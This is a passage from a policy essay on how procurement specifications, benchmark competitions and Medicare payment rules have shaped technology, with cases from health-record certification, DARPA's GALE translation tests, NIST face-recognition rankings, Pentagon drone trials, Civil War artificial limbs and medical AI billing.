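Vendors built what the list required, because customers with uncertified software would forfeit the subsidy. By 2015 about 96% of hospitals had a certified system, which is unusually clear evidence that products met a buyer's demands. The programme's role in causing this is less clear, because many systems could already handle prescriptions and orders, and a voluntary certification scheme had existed since 2006. There is better evidence of its effect on purchases. In *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, published in 2015, Dranove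 and colleagues found that 77% of independent hospitals had adopted electronic records by 2011. They estimated that without the subsidies the figure would have been 67%, and would have reached 77% by 2013, about two years later.

The specification failed most visibly on usability. From 2014 vendors had to follow a user-centred design process for eight functions, most of them related to medicines, and publish their test results. For a 2015 paper, *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*, Ratwani and colleagues read the reports of 41 vendors whose products had all passed certification. A third of the vendors had not stated their design process. 63% had used fewer than the recommended minimum of 15 test users, and only 22% had tested with at least 15 people who had a clinical background.

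Melnick and colleagues surveyed US physicians for *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout Among US Physicians* (2020). The physicians gave their record systems an average of 46 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, which is in the bottom tenth of products that researchers have rated on it. The survey shows that usability was still poor after a decade of certification. It cannot show that certification made usability worse, because it did not compare these systems with uncertified software or with the same software before the programme.

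A function can also be present and work badly. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (2020), by Classen and colleagues, reports a test in which hospitals entered dangerous drug orders for imaginary patients. The average hospital's system caught 54% of the problems in 2009 and 66% in 2018. A system that missed a third of the hazards could still be accurately certified as checking prescriptions. A list of required AI features would have the same problem, because a vendor could add source links to a chatbot's answers, or a warning when the model is unsure, without making either work well. Specifications that describe behaviour, like the Defense Department's call for "minimal refusal rates", avoid this problem, but somebody still has to measure the behaviour properly.

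The evidence on features that vendors never built is mostly complaints from doctors and vendors, who said that certification work made customers' own requests a lower priority. The multitasking model predicts this if the same engineers do both jobs, and it is plausible for a small vendor facing a federal deadline. But nearly every vendor wanted certification, so there are very few vendors without that incentive to compare them with.

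### What a tight specification is good for

American agencies have moved a long way towards open calls. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) reports that about half of the fiscal year 2023 awards under SBIR and a sister programme came from open topics, and that these totalled about $2.2 billion. Since 2022 Congress has required every part of the Defense Department that runs an SBIR programme to hold at least one open competition a year. But Howell and colleagues wrote in the 2021 version of their work that they could not be sure a complete switch would be best, because Conventional competitions may have benefits that do not appear in their data. For example, a battery for a nuclear missile has one customer, and its value to that customer will not show up in venture funding.

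Some products are useful only if they work together, and the early rules for health records specified too little to ensure this. They told vendors to store information but barely required systems to exchange it. *Progress in Interoperability* (Holmgren et al., 2017) found that only about 30% of hospitals in 2015 could find, send, receive and integrate patient records from outside. Competition did not fix this, since a vendor has less to fear from rivals when its customers cannot easily move their records. In 2020, federal rules required certified systems to offer a standard connection through which other software can read a patient's record. This specification is very tight, and it lets outside developers build whatever they like on top of the connection. The Army has a similar aim in replacing its Bradley fighting vehicle. The new vehicle's modular design is supposed to make guns, engines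 and software easy to swap.

A common specification also makes offers easier to compare. In an Open competition, evaluators may have to rank a drone-launched rocket against a training app using only broad marks for technology, team and commercial promise. If every bidder offers to find destroyed houses in aerial photographs, the buyer can test them all on the same photographs, as it does in scored trials. This also helps public buyers justify their decision if a losing bidder challenges it or an auditor asks how officials reached it.

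Once a buyer has chosen a proposal from an open call, it needs a firmer contract that makes the firm's own promises requirements. Otherwise officials will have as little control over the vendor as they had in Project Maven.

An agency can therefore use both approaches in the same purchase, one after the other. Howell and colleagues suggest that agencies use requests for information more often, asking firms what is possible before deciding what they want. A bureau buying wildfire software might learn from such a request that a vendor can already tell mobile homes from bungalows. It could then require that ability, set an accuracy threshold and a file format that emergency crews can open, and leave the choice of model to the vendor.

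## Competitive tests as technical targets

A buyer has to rank the offers it receives, and the fairest way is usually to put them all through the same test. If the test is repeated, developers start working towards it. They do so most readily when they can practise on shared data, each result is a single number, everyone can see the ranking, and the leaders get funding or orders. An engineer can then find out within days whether a new idea raises the score.

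### Scoring speech and translation

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had good reason to want test scores for speech recognition. In 1969 the engineer John Pierce wrote that general-purpose speech recognition seemed far away and that researchers should ask themselves why they were working on it. Machines at the time could recognize about ten words, spoken by one familiar person, and got some 15% of them wrong, according to Olive (2006), in *Language Research at DARPA*. In the 1980s DARPA introduced common benchmarks, so it no longer had to judge a system by its demonstration.

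The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. The score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, because people nearly always agree on which words were spoken in a recording. They agree much less on whether a chatbot is "objective", which the Pentagon now wants to benchmark too. The weakness of the word error rate is that it penalizes a missing "um" as much as a missing "not".

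Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM, with some DARPA funding, published an automatic score called BLEU. It measures how much a machine's output overlaps with a human translation:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human version, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. BP is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 unless the machine's output is shorter than the human's. Without it, a machine could score well by printing only the few words most likely to match.

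Suppose the human translation is "the police arrested two men near the bridge", and one machine writes "a bridge" in place of "the bridge". Seven of its eight words match, as do five of seven pairs of consecutive words, four of six triples and three of five runs of four. Its BLEU score is 0.71. A second machine, whose only error is writing "rebels" for "police", also scores 0.71, although a soldier reading its translation would get a false and possibly dangerous idea of what had happened. In practice, researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, often against several human translations, which evens out some of these accidents.

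Because BLEU needs no human judge, a team could use it many times a day. From 2003, researchers also had a method for adjusting a translation system's settings to raise its BLEU score directly. By 2006 this was so common that Roukos (2006), presenting IBM's latest work in *Rosetta*, noted as a feature of one new model that its training did not optimise any quality score.

By then DARPA was having doubts. Olive called BLEU a great research tool for scores between 20 and 50 (out of 100), but said it was insensitive to whether a translation was accurate or even comprehensible. It also favoured statistical systems, which learn from examples, over systems built on hand-written rules. Olive showed an audience two translated news items, one of them missing its main verb, and asked which came from a system that scored 51 and which from a system that scored 34.

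### GALE and its pass marks

Olive managed DARPA's Global Autonomous Language Exploitation programme, or GALE, which was meant to turn Arabic and Chinese broadcasts and text into English that the military could use. It set accuracy targets that teams had to reach each year to be sure of further funding. Existing systems translated text with about 55% accuracy and speech with 35%. The targets were 75% for text and 65% for speech after one year, and 95% for both after five. Three consortia took part, led by the research company BBN, the research institute SRI and IBM. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, ran the yearly tests.

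DARPA replaced BLEU with a score based on human editing. An editor compared the machine's output with a trusted translation and made the fewest changes that would give it the same meaning. The error rate was then

HTER = (I + D + S + M) / R

where I, D and S are the words the editor inserted, deleted and substituted, M is the number of words or phrases moved, and R is the length of the trusted translation. Accuracy was 1 minus this. In Olive's worked example, the machine had translated the Iraqi city of Baquba as "the city of penalty" and Al-Qaeda, whose name means "the base", as a base. The editor needed 11 changes in 33 words, so the accuracy was 67%.

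This comes closer to what a reader needs, but it is still a count of words. IBM's system once translated a sentence about hybrid buses passing official tests as one about "tests on the Al-Hajeen", which didn't mention buses. The error rate for that sentence was 26%, one point short of the pass mark for text. Olive therefore proposed a second kind of test, in which people read the machine's translation and answered questions about it.

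The human score also depended heavily on who edited the translations. On 18 Arabic news documents, the official editors gave the three teams error rates of 19% to 21%. IBM's own staff edited the same output and got 33% to 34%. With a limit of 25%, all three teams would have passed on the first set of edits and failed on the second. For its full set of news articles, IBM's error rate dropped from 21.2% to 16.5% between the first round of official editing and the final result, without any change to the translations. The procedure took the lower of two edits for each sentence, which is a sensible way to find the fewest changes, but it makes the meaning of "75% accurate" fairly loose.

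With funding at stake, IBM researched ways to predict its own results. It tried to estimate the human score from BLEU and found that its estimate of the error rate for a single news article could easily be off by five or six points. It also built a tool to predict word error rates on untranscribed recordings, and Roukos listed forecasting "government evaluations" among its uses, followed by a smiley. The tool could also help choose better training data, so this work wasn't gaming, but a developer without a pass mark would have had less reason to do it.

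### What GALE changed

Between December and June, the error rate of IBM's speech recognition system fell from 23.2% to 13.5% on one fixed set of Arabic recordings and from 21.7% to 12.6% on a Mandarin set. On Arabic news, the system had an error rate of 13.7% on IBM's practice recordings, which is the figure a team grading itself would have reported, but 24.4% on the recordings NIST used in the official test. Some of the NIST recordings came from a Lebanese broadcaster, and IBM had had very little training data from it.

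The first year's rules also let teams hide weak spots in an average. IBM met the 35% error limit for translated speech on news in both languages but missed it on broadcast conversation, with error rates of 35.6% and 37.1%. Its average across all four was 33.6%, within the limit. DARPA dropped none of the three teams after that year, according to the Southeast Missourian, but it closed this loophole by requiring high accuracy on a very high share of individual documents. There is unusually direct evidence that this contract metric changed what engineers worked on. At least one team went through the documents that had missed the target, listed the most common causes of error and planned its next year's research around them.

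The systems did not have to reach the 95% target before they were used. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported midway through the programme that they were about 75% accurate and already in use in Baghdad. Passing the yearly tests did bring money, though. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reports that BBN met its goals for news text and broadcasts in the first two years and then received awards of $13 million and $5 million.

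It is unclear how much of the progress would have come without the programme. Roukos attributed seven points of IBM's improvement in Arabic speech recognition to particular changes. New recordings and text from the programme's data supplier accounted for 1.2 points, and presumably would not have existed without the programme. Better handling of Arabic's unwritten vowels accounted for 2.0 points and a bigger vocabulary for 1.5. Those two changes were IBM's ideas, but DARPA was funding the researchers who came up with them.

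There was no comparison group, since all three consortia worked under the same targets. The closest substitute is Google, which had no GALE contract but came first in NIST's open Arabic translation test in 2005, before GALE's first evaluation. Statistical translation was clearly advancing without GALE's money. But Google was entering a government test and competing on BLEU, so its result is little evidence of what would have happened without government tests. GALE probably sped up work on Arabic and Chinese news and conversation, but machine translation in general would probably have come without it.

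### Face recognition, where NIST sets no pass mark

Developers submit face recognition algorithms to NIST, which tests them on photographs the developers never see and publishes the results. NIST neither buys the products nor decides who passes, but agencies can use its results as a ready-made evaluation criterion.

The simplest task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. An algorithm gives each pair a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. Two things can go wrong:

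false match rate = pairs of different people accepted / all pairs of different people

false non-match rate = pairs of the same person rejected / all pairs of the same person

Raising the match threshold lowers the false match rate but makes an algorithm reject the right person more often, so neither error rate means much alone. NIST usually holds the false match rate at one in a million and ranks algorithms by how often they then reject the right person. In the March 2026 round, which covered more than 350 algorithms, Iris ID's algorithm wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs, which Biometric Update reports put it 112th. When more than 100 algorithms correctly accept about 99% or more of genuine pairs, a bad camera at the gate may matter more than a vendor's rank.

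Searching a database is harder because, at one false match per million comparisons, a single search of 12 million faces would bring up about 12 wrong people. Searches therefore need much stricter thresholds. In the latest round of this test, in August 2026, the French company Idemia said it came first in most scenarios, including one with 12 million identities. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) cites the company's claim that its errors on visa photographs have fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

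Buyers use these results to choose suppliers and to defend the choice. When Congress asked about bias in 2020, US Customs and Border Protection cited the strong results of NEC, the Japanese company whose software it uses to match travellers' faces. At the time, the agency was running an older version than the one NIST had tested. In slides on NIST's tests, Grother lists the use of such outdated algorithms as a risk. The slides also chart one Denver company's "broad durable gains" from 2017 to 2026. An agency that buys software based on a ranking needs a contract that requires the vendor to supply the ranked version.

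NIST's results over time give a rough idea of how much the testing achieved. In 2018 it reported that the best algorithms had failed in 5% of database searches in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. NIST was testing throughout, but error rates barely fell until developers adopted deep neural networks. The tests did not produce that technique, which came from general image recognition, but they probably led slower companies to adopt it sooner, because customers could see them falling in the rankings.

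### Whether the gaps between groups narrowed

In 2019 NIST reported that the error rates of most face recognition algorithms varied by demographic group. The gaps were largest for false matches, which were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Several algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data was a major cause and that developers could reduce the disparity.

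In 2022 Idemia advertised near-identical false match rates across demographic groups and the fairest results among the 100 most accurate algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Companies are unlikely to advertise their results on a measure that nobody publishes, so NIST's reporting very probably led vendors to compete on reducing the gap between groups, although academic studies and bad press also pushed them to reduce it.

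The evidence for the industry as a whole is thin. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists error rates by age, sex and race for each algorithm, but the table, last updated in March 2025, is a snapshot and does not show a trend. NIST introduced the table's summary measures after the 2019 report and still calls them drafts. NIST's separate tests of software that estimates a person's age show smaller gaps among the newest entries, as of May 2026, but age estimation is a different task from face recognition.

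The answer also depends on whether "narrower" refers to the difference between the groups' error rates or to their ratio. An algorithm might falsely match one pair in 100,000 for one group and ten in 100,000 for another. If a new version cuts both rates by 90%, the difference also shrinks by 90%, but members of the second group are still ten times as likely to be falsely matched. General progress will shrink the difference even if nobody works on fairness. Only a lower ratio would show that developers had worked specifically on fairness.

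Vendors have some room to overstate their results, because NIST reports so many categories that several companies can each claim first place, and because it tests algorithms rather than the products police install. It also can't test how police act on a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that followed a mistaken match. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, though video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

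### Drones ranked for orders

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme ties the ranking to sales. It plans to spend $1.1 billion on small one-way attack drones over four rounds, each built around a competition called a Gauntlet. In the first, in February and March 2026, soldiers and marines with two hours' training flew drones from 26 manufacturers against stationary targets, up to 10 km away in the open and then in a mock town. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the scoring combined strike accuracy, set-up time and time to find the target with the operators' opinions and the firm's manufacturing capacity. There was no jamming, and the scoring gave no separate credit for autonomy.

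Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, won with 99.3 points. Its drone trails a fibre-optic cable and needs a human pilot. Officials cautioned on the programme's website that the leaderboard was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

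The second round changed the incentives. Its rules are in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through a Defense Department contracting channel.

| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | Both open-country and urban strikes | Strikes at 5–20 km, close-quarters attack, or both |
| Jamming | None | Central to the test |
| Price per drone | Up to $5,000 | $4,500 (long range) or $3,500 (close quarters), plus munitions |
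| Planned orders | 30,000 drones from 11 firms | About 60,000 drones, up to five places per mission |

Because the buyer fixed the price in advance, a drone that was cheaper to make won no extra points. The vendor kept the saving, like the contractor in Hart and colleagues' prison model. Unlike that contractor, a vendor whose cost-cutting made its drone worse could lose its place in the next round. First place in the long-range mission brought an order for 8,000 drones and fifth place 4,000, a difference of $18 million before munitions.

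The published categories were mission performance, operator assessment, and supply chain and production. Autonomy still had no separate score. The rules listed automatic target recognition, navigation without a pilot and control of several drones by one person as optional features that might be "a key differentiator". These features could raise a vendor's score indirectly, because the scoring heavily weighted accuracy, speed and the mental load on the operator, and a drone that can finish an attack after losing its radio link has an advantage under jamming. A vendor could get the same credit in other ways, for instance by controlling the drone through a cable.

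Both winners advertised autonomy. Neros, first in close quarters and third at long range, said its Archer AI can fly itself to a target the operator has picked. Perennial Autonomy, first at long range, spoke of "precise, autonomous engagement". Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, gives their orders as 14,000 and 8,000 drones, exactly the quantities set for those places in the posted table. The scoring calculations are secret, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much the autonomous features contributed to the results.

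### What the drone trials caused

Officials pointed to a large improvement in range. All 11 designs in the long-range test reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of drones had reached 10 km in the first Gauntlet, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Some of this improvement is surely real, but the figure would have risen even if no firm had changed its design. Before the second Gauntlet, a qualifying event cut the field from 49 manufacturers to 19 and eliminated any long-range drone that could not fly 10 km. Vendors could also enter a drone built for distance alone, whereas in the first round the same drone had to work in a town.

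Individual companies' results offer better clues. XTEND Reality, Vector and Swarm Defense Technologies won no orders in March but made the leaderboard in September. Skycutter fell from first place to fourth at long range and did not place in close quarters. The three newcomers may have improved their drones, or the new missions may have suited the drones they already had.

Skycutter's case makes it unusually easy to separate the buyer's influence from other influences. SkyFall was already making 123,000 of these drones a month for the war in Ukraine, so the Pentagon did not shape how they fly. But the programme bars Chinese components, and Skycutter and SkyFall redesigned the drone to remove them, as Skycutter's representative explained in Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The pass/fail rule therefore changed the product, while the scored trial identified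 flight performance that already existed. Similarly, Neros was selling an earlier Archer to the Marine Corps before the programme began, and the war had already given every drone maker a reason to work on guidance that survives jamming.

There are no public reports of cheating, and the second round made it harder. Vendors did not know the full scenarios in advance, and military operators flew the drones without the vendors' help. Each finalist also had to deliver 120 drones beforehand, and the trial used drones from that batch, so a firm could not win with a single carefully built prototype. However, the secrecy also gives developers less reason to build a feature, because they cannot see how many points it earns, and most of the programme's guidance on autonomy is only a hint.

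NSWC Crane's *Drone Dominance Program Phase I* (2025), the Navy's original notice, describes the programme as an "advanced market commitment". An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated standard. This programme is looser because the government may change the quantities, and the standard is a ranking against other competitors. By late August, the government had ordered 22,320 of the 30,000 drones announced after the first round and received 13,440, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The article attributes the slow deliveries to a shortage of motors, batteries and chips from outside China. Neros, the first to deliver in full, received a bonus order for 2,000 more drones as a reward for its manufacturing performance.

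## Payment for each use of a medical algorithm

Medicare influences developers mainly through the prices it pays doctors and hospitals, since it does not run contests like the Pentagon's drone trials. The clearest historical evidence that such prices can steer inventors comes from artificial limbs.

### Artificial limbs in two wars

About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the American Civil War with an amputated limb. A board of physicians certified designs as serviceable, each soldier chose a maker from the approved list, and the government paid $75 for an artificial leg or $50 for an artificial arm. For nearly all models, the maker could not charge the soldier extra. One leading manufacturer told officials that a leg cost $150 to make, though figures from the 1860 census suggest that the government's price covered about three-quarters of the cost of a leg and two-thirds of the cost of an arm.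 At these prices, makers had to find cheaper methods or lose money on every sale.

Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, tested whether inventors responded to these terms. Patent counts would measure only how much people invented, so the researchers also had to find out what each invention was meant to improve. They read about 1,200 patents from around the Civil War and the First World War, roughly 500 of them for artificial limbs and similar devices, and recorded which traits each one emphasised. One inventor, for example, praised a knee joint for its "great simplicity, and therefore cheapness". The researchers then used these records to train a machine-learning model that looked for keywords, synonyms and the words around them, and applied it to about 750,000 patents.

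Three of the traits, low cost, simplicity and adjustability, concerned production. Adjustability meant making a standard product and fitting it to the wearer later. Before the Civil War, an average of 16% of limb patents emphasised each of these traits. During the war the average rose by about 19 percentage points, while it barely changed in comparable fields of invention. The table shows the change in each trait's share of limb patents, in percentage points.

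| Trait | US, Civil War | US, First World War | Britain, First World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | +15 | +8 | +3 |
| Simplicity | +24 | +4 | +23 |
| Adjustability | +17 | +10 | +12 |
| Comfort | +15 | −12 | −23 |
| Attachments for work | +5 | +7 | +11 |

By the First World War, military doctors and officials, rather than the soldiers themselves, chose which artificial limbs soldiers received. They wanted veterans back in jobs and cared less about comfort. Some had patients toughen their stumps by pounding them on a hard surface. Inventors began to write less about comfort and more about attachments for hammering, welding and woodwork. The government's contracts for limbs in that war are poorly documented, but the usual military contract covered a supplier's costs and added a profit, which gave suppliers little reason to keep costs down.

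Artificial legs became more comfortable during the Civil War, even though a low fixed price might be expected to reduce quality, as it does in Hart and colleagues' prison model. Soldiers could choose among makers at no cost to themselves, so a maker of painful legs would probably have lost customers. A low price may therefore reduce quality less when the person who uses the product also chooses it.

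Clemens and Rogers had only two wars to compare, and the wars differed in much more than how governments paid for limbs. The British figures also fit the price explanation badly. British inventors emphasised simplicity in the First World War almost as much as Americans had in the Civil War, though Clemens and Rogers coded the British patents with a cruder keyword search. The evidence on work attachments is weaker because they added that trait only after a reviewer suggested it, and the American increase is of borderline statistical significance.

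A comparison within the Civil War is more persuasive. The government paid less for artificial arms than for artificial legs relative to their cost, and patents for arms shifted further towards cheap production. Inventors of both worked during the same war, so the lower payment is a likely reason for the larger shift.

The limbs were not necessarily good. After the war, most Union veterans took cash when the government offered it in place of a new limb. In *Procurement regimes and medical innovation*, a summary of their work, Clemens and Rogers also caution that their results do not translate directly into a policy recommendation, since inventions that raise quality can be very valuable.

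### Lower prices without a boom in demand

A low price makes cost-saving inventions more valuable, but it also leaves less money to pay for invention. During the Civil War, sales of artificial limbs grew so fast that the second effect was not visible. Inventors took out 15 patents for artificial limbs in the five years around 1859 and 87 in the five years around 1865.

In *The Long-Run Impacts of Regulated Price Cuts*, Ji and Rogers (2024) studied price cuts without such a boom. Starting in 2009, Medicare cut the prices it paid for some home medical equipment, such as wheelchairs and oxygen machines, first by a flat 9.5% and then through auctions among suppliers. Prices in these categories ended up 61% lower than in categories that Medicare left alone. Submissions of new devices to their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), fell by 25%, and US patents fell by 75%. In *Research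 Statement*, Rogers gives newer estimates of 29% fewer new models and roughly 80% fewer patents.

Manufacturers cut their costs largely by moving production to outside contractors, especially foreign ones. The share of devices that needed repair or replacement roughly tripled. Ji and Rogers found no change in the direction of innovation, so the Civil War result may not carry over to an industry that has easier ways to save money. Their study is much better evidence that a lower price reduces the amount of invention.

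It also identifies a weakness in Medicare's billing codes for home equipment, which distinguish products by features such as size and material but not by brand or quality. A supplier received the same amount for a good wheelchair as for a poor one with the same code, so it had a reason to buy the cheapest that qualified. Codes for algorithms usually work the same way. They describe what the software does, and the payment is the same however well the software does it, as long as the FDA has allowed it onto the market.

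### How Medicare sets a price for software

Most billing codes for medical services are CPT codes, which the American Medical Association maintains. A new kind of software usually starts with a temporary code, which lets insurers track its use but has no national price. To get a permanent code, supporters generally have to show that many doctors already use the service and that published studies support it. The first requirement is hard for developers to meet, because doctors are reluctant to use a service that nobody pays them for.

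Even when a service has a code, Medicare or one of its regional contractors decides separately whether to cover it. The price then depends on where the patient is treated. For someone admitted to hospital, Medicare pays a fixed amount for the stay based on the diagnosis, and that amount has to cover any software. For outpatients, Medicare groups services of similar cost and pays one rate per group. In a doctor's office, it uses a fee schedule based on the doctor's work and the expenses of running the practice.

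These methods suit services that use up staff time and supplies. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, acknowledges that its outpatient method makes an algorithm hard to price, as Becker's reports in *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. Most of an algorithm's cost is in developing and testing it, but analysing one more scan costs almost nothing. The average cost per scan therefore depends on how many scans the software analyses, which depends partly on the price Medicare sets.

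In July 2026 CMS proposed a category called "Software as a Medical Service". The law firm WSGR's *CMS Proposes Payment Frameworks for "Software as a Medical Service"* (2026) describes it as the agency's first attempt to pay for clinical software as a category of its own, instead of as part of the payment for another procedure. The proposal covered 36 billing codes, compared with 19 in Zabinski and colleagues' figures for 2023, although the two lists may use different definitions. CMS planned to move 21 of the codes into temporary payment groups, which the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) calls "a structured holding pen", and to keep their rates close to 2026 levels.

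*Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a payment rule in November, but that officials are still asking the industry how to value it. A company that starts work on an algorithm today can reasonably expect Medicare to pay for some software of this kind, but it is much harder to predict how much Medicare will pay by the time the product is ready.

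### The add-on payment in numbers

The new technology add-on payment covers part of a product's cost, but only if the whole stay costs the hospital more than Medicare's fixed price:

add-on = 65% × the smaller of T and (C − P)

T is the average cost of the technology per case, C is the hospital's cost for the stay and P is Medicare's fixed payment. If C is below P, the add-on is zero.

In October 2020 Medicare began making add-on payments for Viz LVO, software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke caused by a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist. The maximum payment was $1,040, which implies an average cost of $1,600 per case.

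| Hospital's cost for the stay | Excess over $15,000 | Add-on |
|---|---|---|
| $14,500 | None | $0 |
| $15,800 | $800 | $520 |
| $16,600 | $1,600 | $1,040 |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | $1,040 |

This formula rewards good software rather poorly. If faster treatment reduces the cost of a stay from $16,600 to $15,000, the hospital saves $1,600 but loses the $1,040 add-on and keeps only $560, whereas a Civil War limb maker who saved $10 on a leg kept all of it. The formula also gives the vendor less reason to lower its price. If the average cost of the software dropped from $1,600 to $800 and Medicare recalculated the maximum, a hospital with expensive cases would keep only $280 of the $800 reduction.

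Subscriptions complicate the calculation further because the payment would be most generous to large hospitals, which need it least. Suppose, again with invented figures, that hospitals pay $80,000 a year for a stroke tool and use it on an average of 50 eligible patients. That gives the same cost of $1,600 per case and maximum payment of $1,040. A large hospital with 200 eligible patients could collect up to $208,000, while a small one with ten could collect at most $10,400, though both pay $80,000 for the subscription.

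Medicare's rule for fiscal year 2027 includes an add-on payment for a newer tool made by Aidoc, an Israeli company. The tool flags a wide range of urgent conditions on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The consultants' *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* (2026) gives the maximum as $137.53 per case, which implies an average cost of about $212. The amount may differ from Viz LVO's partly because hospitals scan many more abdomens than suspected strokes, and so spread a subscription over more patients. CMS asked the public how to calculate the cost per case for subscription software and whether to update the figure every year, but it has not decided.

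The sums are still small by Medicare's standards. CMS (2026) expects its extra payments for stays involving new technologies of all kinds to rise by about $779 million in fiscal 2027. Hospitals would have to receive the maximum payment for Aidoc's tool in almost 57,000 stays to account for 1% of that increase.

### Which algorithms got built, and which got used

A billing code did not guarantee that doctors would use a tool. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 16 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes created for medical AI. Only two kinds of tool had passed 10,000 claims: those for assessing coronary artery disease (about 67,000) and those for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage (about 15,000). Most of the others had hardly any.

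Use has grown since then. HeartFlow, which makes the software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries, reported in its 2025 share prospectus that doctors had used it for 132,000 patients in 2024 alone. That is about twice the number of coronary claims in Wu and colleagues' study, although HeartFlow's count includes patients outside the United States.

A claims database also omits any tool that has no code, including most AI in radiology. By mid-2025 the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology, while CMS's 2026 proposal listed 36 codes for all medical software. These counts exaggerate the gap, since one code can cover several competing products and many of the listed devices are scanner features that no hospital would expect to bill for separately. Even so, developers built hundreds of radiology tools without a payment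 for each use. Some hospitals buy such tools because they save radiologists' time or get urgent patients treated sooner.

The best-known tools that did get paid also existed before the payment.

| Tool | FDA authorisation | Start of its code or add-on |
|---|---|---|
| HeartFlow's coronary analysis | November 2014 | January 2018 |
| IDx-DR (diabetic retinopathy) | April 2018 | January 2021 |
| Viz LVO (stroke) | February 2018 | October 2020 |

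Medicare's decisions therefore cannot have caused anyone to begin work on these products, though the hope of payment could have. Investors routinely ask how a medical start-up will get paid, and some may have funded HeartFlow years early because they expected a code. Clinical trials published in 2015 were another obvious cause of stroke software. They showed that removing the clot through a catheter greatly helps many patients with a blocked large artery, so hospitals suddenly had a strong reason to find those patients quickly. Aidoc and another competitor, RapidAI, also had FDA clearance for stroke tools before the add-on began.

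A better test would repeat Ji and Rogers's home equipment study with algorithms, comparing FDA submissions for paid and unpaid kinds of software. If payment steers development, new products should start to cluster in the paid categories a few years after payment begins.

The claim that payment affects which tools hospitals choose has more support. Bettelheim reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center found Medicare's narrow payment rules have limited the adoption of some promising clinical tools. Health systems have instead prioritized administrative AI, which brings more reliable financial benefits. Developers probably notice this. A start-up that can build either a tool for reading scans or one for preparing insurance claims has a good reason to choose the second, even if the first would help patients more.

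Payment by code may also favour narrow products, because a tool that answers one clinical question fits easily into one code. A general model that checks a scan for dozens of conditions is harder to fit, and its maker may earn no more for detecting thirty conditions than for detecting one. Medicare pays a single add-on of at most $137.53 for Aidoc's tool, which covers many conditions. If Medicare instead paid separately for each condition, companies would have a reason to split one model into many products.

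### The trouble with rewarding volume

The main argument for paying per use is that the money goes to software that doctors actually use. A hospital that gets a fee for each analysis has a reason to fit the software into its daily work, and poorer hospitals can recover some of the cost as they go. More use is also a benefit when too few patients get the service, as with the yearly eye examination that many people with diabetes skip. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial in which some young patients were offered an AI examination during their ordinary diabetes appointment and the others were referred to an eye specialist. All of the first group completed the examination within six months, compared with 22% of the second.

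Wider use can also lead to better products. Clemens and Olsen cite an earlier study of 34 new pieces of medical equipment, in which doctors helped design 18 of the prototypes and brought the key idea to the manufacturer in another 11 cases. They also found that medical patenting rose most in the states where the introduction of Medicare expanded insurance coverage most. A radiologist who uses an algorithm every day can likewise notice what it misses, although the developer still has to listen and retrain the algorithm.

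The objection to a fee per use is that it pays for volume whether or not patients benefit. This is a bigger problem for software than for most medical products because each extra use costs so little to provide. Computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms, was an expensive example for Medicare. Medicare began paying extra for it in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

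*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) later compared about 626,000 digital mammograms read with or without the software. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The software cost the United States more than $400 million a year. It was much cruder than current AI, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well newer tools read mammograms. But the payment had helped make it standard before anyone had good evidence that it worked, and its makers had little financial reason to find out.

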